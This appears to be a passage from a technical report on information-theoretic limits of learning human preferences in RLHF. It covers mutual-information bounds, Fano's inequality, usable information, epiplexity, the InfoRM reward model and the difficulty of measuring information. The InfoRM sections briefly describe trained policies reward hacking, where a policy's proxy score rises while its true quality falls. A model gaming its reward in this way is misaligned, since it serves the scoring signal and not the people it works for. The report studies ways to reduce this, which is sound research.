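When the judge and the student shared a starting model, the judge's scores had a correlation of 0.98 to 1.00 with the student's log-probabilities, so the reward mostly favoured text that the student was already likely to write.

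These experiments show that hidden traits can pass through scores and preference labels, but neither used a reward model fitted to human comparisons. Judges that evaluate responses by generating text, as in systems like DeepSeek-V4, also differ from judges that score responses by log-probability. When Magistrali and colleagues asked a judge to state which of two responses it preferred, a trait supplied only by its instructions didn't transfer in the intended direction. They compared a student trained on the judge's choices with one trained on the reversed choices. The first student favoured the animal more than the second on 0% of questions for cats, 12% for lions and 34% for pandas. With a judge fine-tuned to have the trait and given the same instructions, the figures were 2%, 84% and 62%.

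## What does a valid information bound say about behaviour?

The conditional bound limits how much someone who already has the starting model and the prompts could learn about people's preferences by examining the policy. People who use the policy care instead about how good its answers are.

### Bits and stakes

Mutual information depends only on probabilities, so raising the stakes of a choice doesn't change it. Suppose hospital patients plan their meals with an assistant, and V consists of two fair bits about each patient. The first is whether the patient needs recipes without peanuts, and the second is whether the patient likes ingredients in alphabetical order. If one policy learns only the first bit and another learns only the second, each carries 1 bit about V, but only the first policy can prevent an allergic reaction.

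A policy can also carry information about V without acting on it. Let V be a fair bit that records whether people want short or long answers. Suppose training produces a policy that opens with "Hi" if they want short answers and "Hello" if they want long ones. In both cases, its answers are equally likely to be short or long. The greeting reveals V, so I(V;Π) is 1 bit, yet people get the length they want only half the time.

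When the reward model provides very little information, the bound does limit behaviour. Let satisfaction with a policy range from 0 to 1. Compare the real policy with one trained in the same way, from the same starting model and prompts, for other people, whose preferences are an independent draw from those that B and X′ leave possible. By Pinsker's inequality, a standard result about KL divergence, the original people's average satisfaction is higher with their own policy by at most

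√(0.347 × I(V;Π|B,X′)),

with the information in bits. If the conditional bound holds, I(V;R|B,X′) can replace I(V;Π|B,X′) in this formula. A reward model that adds 0.01 bits to B and X′ can then raise average satisfaction by at most 0.059. At 2.9 bits the limit reaches 1, which is no limit at all, so the 9,400-bit ceiling for 50,000 noisy comparisons implies nothing about average satisfaction.

### From bits to errors

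Fano's inequality gives a minimum rate of error when there are many possible targets. Cao applies it to a chain U → H → Y, given a public context S, where U is what a person wants, H is their internal judgement and Y is the feedback they express. By the data-processing inequality, the feedback carries no more information about U than the weaker of the two stages lets through. If someone's judgement could convey 4 bits but the interface offers only a thumbs up or a thumbs down, the feedback carries at most 1 bit.

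Suppose there are 1,024 equally likely targets, which is 10 bits of uncertainty, and the feedback carries 4 bits. That leaves 6 bits. The policy now guesses a target and is wrong with probability e. Someone who knows the guess needs at most 1 bit to learn whether it is right. If it is wrong, they need just under 10 bits to learn which of the other 1,023 targets is the true one. The remaining uncertainty is therefore at most 1 + 10e bits, so

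6 ≤ 1 + 10e, and e ≥ 0.5.

With M equally likely targets, the same steps give e ≥ 1 − (I(U;Y|S) + 1)/log₂ M.

Feedback that gives the right target half the time, and a random wrong one otherwise, carries 4.0 bits, and a policy that follows it is wrong 50% of the time. Feedback that narrows the list to 64 targets also carries 4 bits, but a policy that picks one of the 64 is wrong 98% of the time. The bound therefore gives only a minimum error, and the actual error depends on which targets the feedback distinguishes.

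The error rate doesn't measure how much harm each error does. To get a guaranteed loss, Cao multiplies the error rate by the smallest loss that a wrong target can cause. That smallest loss is 1 for a task where every wrong answer is equally bad. If the 1,024 targets are rankings of ten responses, and the loss is the share of pairs in the wrong order, two rankings may differ on only one of 45 pairs, which reduces the guaranteed loss from 0.5 to 0.011.

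Cao's theorem assumes that the target's index, meaning its number in the list from 1 to 1,024, is independent of S. That is a strong assumption if S includes a starting model trained on a lot of text about what people want. If S already holds 3 bits about the target, the uncertainty starts at 7 bits, and 4 bits of feedback reduce it to 3. The same steps now give 3 ≤ 1 + 10e, so the guaranteed minimum error is only 0.2.

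In that case, a lower bound of 0.5 on the error would be false. Suppose S narrows the list to 128 targets, and the feedback is the right target 69% of the time and a random one of the other 127 otherwise. It then carries 3.9 bits, and a policy that follows it has an error of 0.31.

Cao also concludes that more labels alone cannot lower the floor. In Cao's model, each piece of feedback concerns a new target, so extra examples teach the policy how to interpret feedback but give no information about the next target. If all the comparisons depend on a single V, as in most of the examples so far, each new comparison can add information about V and the floor can fall.

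### Information that takes work to use

Mutual information also doesn't depend on how much computation is needed to use the information. Suppose a company writes down what its users want and encrypts the note with RSA, a cipher whose encryption key is public. The private key can in principle be worked out from the public one, though doing so would take an impractical amount of time. The encrypted note and the public key together therefore contain as much information about the users' wishes as the original note, and decryption makes that information usable without adding any.

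By contrast, a note scrambled with a secret string of fair coin tosses carries 0 bits about the original text by itself, however long someone works on it. The same is true of the bit that a coin toss flipped in an earlier example.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give a precise definition of usable information. An observer may use only prediction rules from a certain family F. Let H_F(V|R) be the lowest average value of −log₂ f(v|r) that any rule f in F achieves, where f(v|r) is the probability that the rule gives to the true value v after seeing r. Let H_F(V) be the lowest value without R. The usable information is

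I_F(R→V) = H_F(V) − H_F(V|R).

If F contains every possible rule, the usable information equals I(V;R). With a smaller family, a representation can carry a lot of mutual information but very little usable information, as *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes a version for single cases, which is negative when the observer would have predicted the case better by ignoring the input.

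In the earlier example of tone and length, the winning tone R and the starting model's habit B together determined V, their exclusive-or. Suppose an observer receives both R and B but can predict V only with rules of the form σ(w₁R + w₂B + c). The best such rule gives each value of V a probability of one half in every case, so the usable information is 0 bits, although the mutual information is 1 bit. Supplying the exclusive-or as a third input raises the usable information to 1 bit and leaves the mutual information unchanged.

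A policy can hold more usable information about V than its reward model, even if V → R → Π is a Markov chain. A reward model that recognises good summaries contains information about what they look like, but finding one requires a search, whereas the trained policy can write one directly. This makes it possible for online training to beat offline training from the same comparisons, as Swamy and colleagues found.

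Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, go further and drop the target variable. One of their motivating cases is AlphaZero, a program that learned to play chess at a superhuman level from the rules alone. The rules and training algorithm have a short description, so by the usual measures of information it learned almost nothing.

The epiplexity of a dataset is the length of the program that models it best within a time limit. The best program is the one that minimises its own length plus the average number of bits needed to encode the data with its help. Epiplexity represents the structure that a limited observer can learn. The average number of bits needed for the data is the time-bounded entropy, which represents what still looks random to that observer.

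A secure pseudorandom generator expands a short random seed into a long string. If the seed has 256 bits, the output has at most 256 bits of entropy, however long it is. For an observer with realistic computing time, however, the computation creates apparent randomness but almost no learnable structure. Finzi and colleagues prove that the output's time-bounded entropy, which measures this randomness, is close to the full length of the string, while its epiplexity, which measures the structure, is close to a small constant.

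In one experiment, language models were trained to predict the state of a row of 64 cells after 48 steps of a simple cellular-automaton rule. The models quickly mastered rule 15, made no progress on rule 30, and kept improving on rule 54. Only rule 54 produced much epiplexity, or learnable structure. The three rules are about equally short, so the amount of learnable structure in generated data depends heavily on the computation that generated it.

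A limited learner might likewise learn a lot from a policy's samples. But epiplexity has no target variable, so a high value doesn't show that the structure learned concerns what people want. Finzi and colleagues warn that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee good performance on any particular task.

Xu and colleagues say that computation can create usable information, and they describe this as a violation of the data-processing inequality. Nottingham replies in a blog post that the extra information comes from the choice of processing function, which someone had to learn from other data. One supposed counterexample uses a function that subtracts from each data point the true mean of the distribution that produced it. Nottingham points out that an observer wouldn't know that mean, so the function adds new information. In this report's terms, the output depends on a second source, so the Markov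 chain assumption doesn't hold.

Nottingham says the same about decryption, because an observer has to know the language to recognise the right text. That is less convincing for RSA, where anyone can check a guess by encrypting it with the public key. The simpler reply is that the theorem concerns mutual information, which decryption leaves unchanged, so the theorem still holds. Usable information and epiplexity are different quantities, and Finzi and colleagues agree that what computation creates "is not Shannon or algorithmic information".

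### Discarding details of a response

A reward model can also become more useful by discarding information, if it discards the right kind. Let V be a fair bit for whether people prefer formal or casual answers. One reward model represents only how formal a response is, and gives higher scores to the kind people prefer. It discards nearly everything in the text, but I(V;R) is 1 bit. Another reward model represents every word, but a coin toss determines whether it scores formal or casual answers higher, so I(V;R) is 0 bits.

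Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, train a reward model to discard details of responses. If Z is the internal representation from which the model computes its scores, the training objective is

I(Z;choice) − β × I(text;Z|choice).

The first term favours representations that predict people's choices, and the second penalises any detail about the responses that the choices don't account for. Exact values are impractical to compute, so training maximises a lower bound on the objective. The aim is to stop the reward model from relying on features such as length, which may happen to correlate with the preferred response in the training data.

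If people don't care about length, discarding it loses no information about V. But optimising the objective can also discard features that matter. Suppose a feature takes 1 bit to represent and adds only 0.01 bits about the choice, because few comparisons depend on it. Including it raises the first term by 0.01 and the second by 0.99β, so dropping it improves the objective if β is above about 0.01. A warning about a dangerous drug interaction could be such a feature. A reward model that no longer represents these warnings can't score responses by whether they include them, even if people want them.

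Miao and colleagues first tested the method in a simulation where a large "gold" reward model labelled pairs of responses in place of people. In one version of the dataset, they reversed 25% of the labels. They then trained smaller reward models on the labels and a policy with 1.4 billion weights against each one. With a standard reward model, the policy's score from that model kept rising late in training while its gold score fell. With InfoRM, both scores kept rising, with or without the reversed labels.

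They also trained a 7-billion-parameter policy using real human comparisons, and GPT-4 judged the responses. On requests for help, the InfoRM policy beat the standard one in 54.5% of cases and lost in 12.0%. Against the standard method with a KL penalty, it won in 49.0% of cases and lost in 19.5%.

The 2025 extension, *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, covers four language models and adds a penalty called IBL. The penalty grows with the distance between a response's representation in InfoRM and those of responses from the fine-tuned starting model. Responses that GPT-4 identified as reward hacking tended to lie far from the starting model's responses. The table shows how often policies trained with InfoRM won and lost on a set of prompts about harmful requests, as judged by GPT-4. The remaining cases were ties.

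| Language model | InfoRM against standard | InfoRM against standard with KL penalty | InfoRM with IBL against standard with KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 63.6% to 7.6% | 34.9% to 28.4% | 42.8% to 16.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 68.6% to 9.5% | 37.6% to 32.9% | 45.2% to 20.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.7% to 5.9% | 29.7% to 37.8% | 33.9% to 27.1% |
| Llama3-8B | 69.2% to 6.5% | 25.1% to 27.3% | 42.1% to 18.8% |

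On these prompts, an ordinary KL penalty removed most of InfoRM's advantage. InfoRM without IBL lost more often than it won with two of the four language models. On requests for help, however, it beat the standard method with a KL penalty on all four.

IBL depends only on the reward model and on responses from the starting model, so it adds no source of information about V. The conditional bound is the same with and without IBL, but the policies behave differently.

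The reward models differed in accuracy mainly on data from outside the training datasets. InfoRM was more accurate than the standard reward model on all four benchmarks of this kind, by 0.4 to 6.2 percentage points. On unseen comparisons from the training datasets, the difference ranged from −0.4 to 2.4 points. Both kinds of reward model learned from the same comparisons and started from the same language model, so the same ceiling applied to their information about V. The results are consistent with InfoRM discarding misleading features, but they don't measure how many bits about V either reward model carries.

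### What experiments can measure

Measuring those bits directly is very hard. Each sample consists of one set of preferences and the resulting reward model, so it takes a full training run. In *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, McAllester and Stratos (2018) consider methods that compute a lower bound from N samples and are correct with probability at least 99% for every possible distribution. They prove that any such method almost always returns at most 2 ln N + 5 nats, where one nat is about 1.44 bits.

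With 100 training runs, the most that can be certified is 20 bits. A million runs would raise this to 47 bits, and certifying 9,400 bits would take about 10¹⁴¹⁴ runs. This is because N samples from a distribution with many more than N² equally likely values will probably all be different. The samples then look the same whether the number of possible values is large or infinite, so a conservative estimate has to allow for the smaller number. The 9,400-bit ceiling is an upper bound calculated from the known number and error rate of the labels, so this limit doesn't apply to it.

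Methods without such a guarantee can still be useful, but their errors are hard to predict. Xu and colleagues note that one popular estimator can never return more than the logarithm of its batch size, which is 10 bits for a batch of 1,024. *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* (2025) describes a test in which every estimator returned too low a value even with practically unlimited data. In *MMG* (2025), several estimators underestimated true values between 10 and 15, which are tiny compared with the ceiling for a preference dataset. Foresti, Franzese and colleagues (2026) compared three classes of estimator in *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* and found that each outperformed the others in some settings.

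Usable information is easier to estimate. Xu and colleagues prove that for simple families of rules, such as linear ones, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. However, the result depends on the family chosen. If a classifier can guess V correctly more often from a policy's answers than from a reward model's weights, the weights may just be harder to read, which would not violate the data-processing inequality.

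We might instead try to test directly whether V and Π are independent given R. In *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (2018), Shah and Peters proved that no useful test works for all continuous distributions. If a test raises a false alarm at most 5% of the time for every conditionally independent distribution, it detects any real dependence at most 5% of the time. *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (2025) explains that every dependent case has a "blind spot", an independent case that the test can't distinguish from it. For example, the far decimal places of a score could contain information about V that no test of practical size would detect.

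Sutherland (2026), in *Conditional Independence Is Not (Quite) Pointwise Testable*, considers a weaker guarantee, under which the false-alarm rate only has to fall to 5% eventually, after a number of samples that can differ between distributions. Every such test still has some dependent distributions that it detects barely more than 5% of the time, however many samples it gets. But Sutherland also constructs a test that detects every dependent distribution more than 5% of the time, and whose detection rate approaches 100% when the dependence exceeds a chosen threshold.

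Conditional independence is much easier to test in two special cases. If the conditioning variable is discrete, a tester can group the samples by its value and test for independence within each group. A reward model's weights are discrete on a computer, but two training runs almost never produce the same weights, so each group would contain a single run. The test is also easier when the tester knows the distribution of one variable given the conditioning variable. A researcher who simulates people's preferences by drawing V independently of B and X′ knows the distribution of V given both of them. The distribution of V given R as well is harder to know, because it depends on how training turns labels into a reward model.

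Simulation also lets researchers measure small amounts of information. Suppose a researcher invents 16 equally likely sets of preferences, draws one for each of many training runs, and uses a classifier to predict from the policy's answers which set was drawn. If the classifier is right 90% of the time on new runs, Fano's inequality implies that the answers carry at least 3.1 of the possible 4 bits. The simulation by Miao and colleagues measured how well the policy satisfied the simulated preferences. It couldn't provide such a bound, because a single gold reward model gives V only one value.

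If the researcher simulates preferences V by drawing them independently of an existing starting model B, then I(V;B) is zero. This is a drawback because a starting model may contain a lot of information about real people. To include this source of information in the simulation, the researcher would have to train the starting model on text that reflects the simulated preferences.

A researcher can look for a bypass by holding one reward model fixed and changing the simulated preferences everywhere else, for instance in the rule that picks a checkpoint. If the policies change by more than random variation would explain, V is reaching them by another route. This test would miss the bypass in the example of tone and length, because there V reaches the policy only through the reward model, which the test holds fixed.

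Swapping one model at a time shows which component changes the policy's behaviour. The InfoRM experiments replaced the reward model and kept the starting model, while Razin and colleagues varied the starting model under the same reward models. Neither swap measures bits about V. The effect of one model can also depend on the other. In the tone example, the same change of reward model lengthens the answers with one starting model and shortens them with the other, so a researcher has to train all four combinations.
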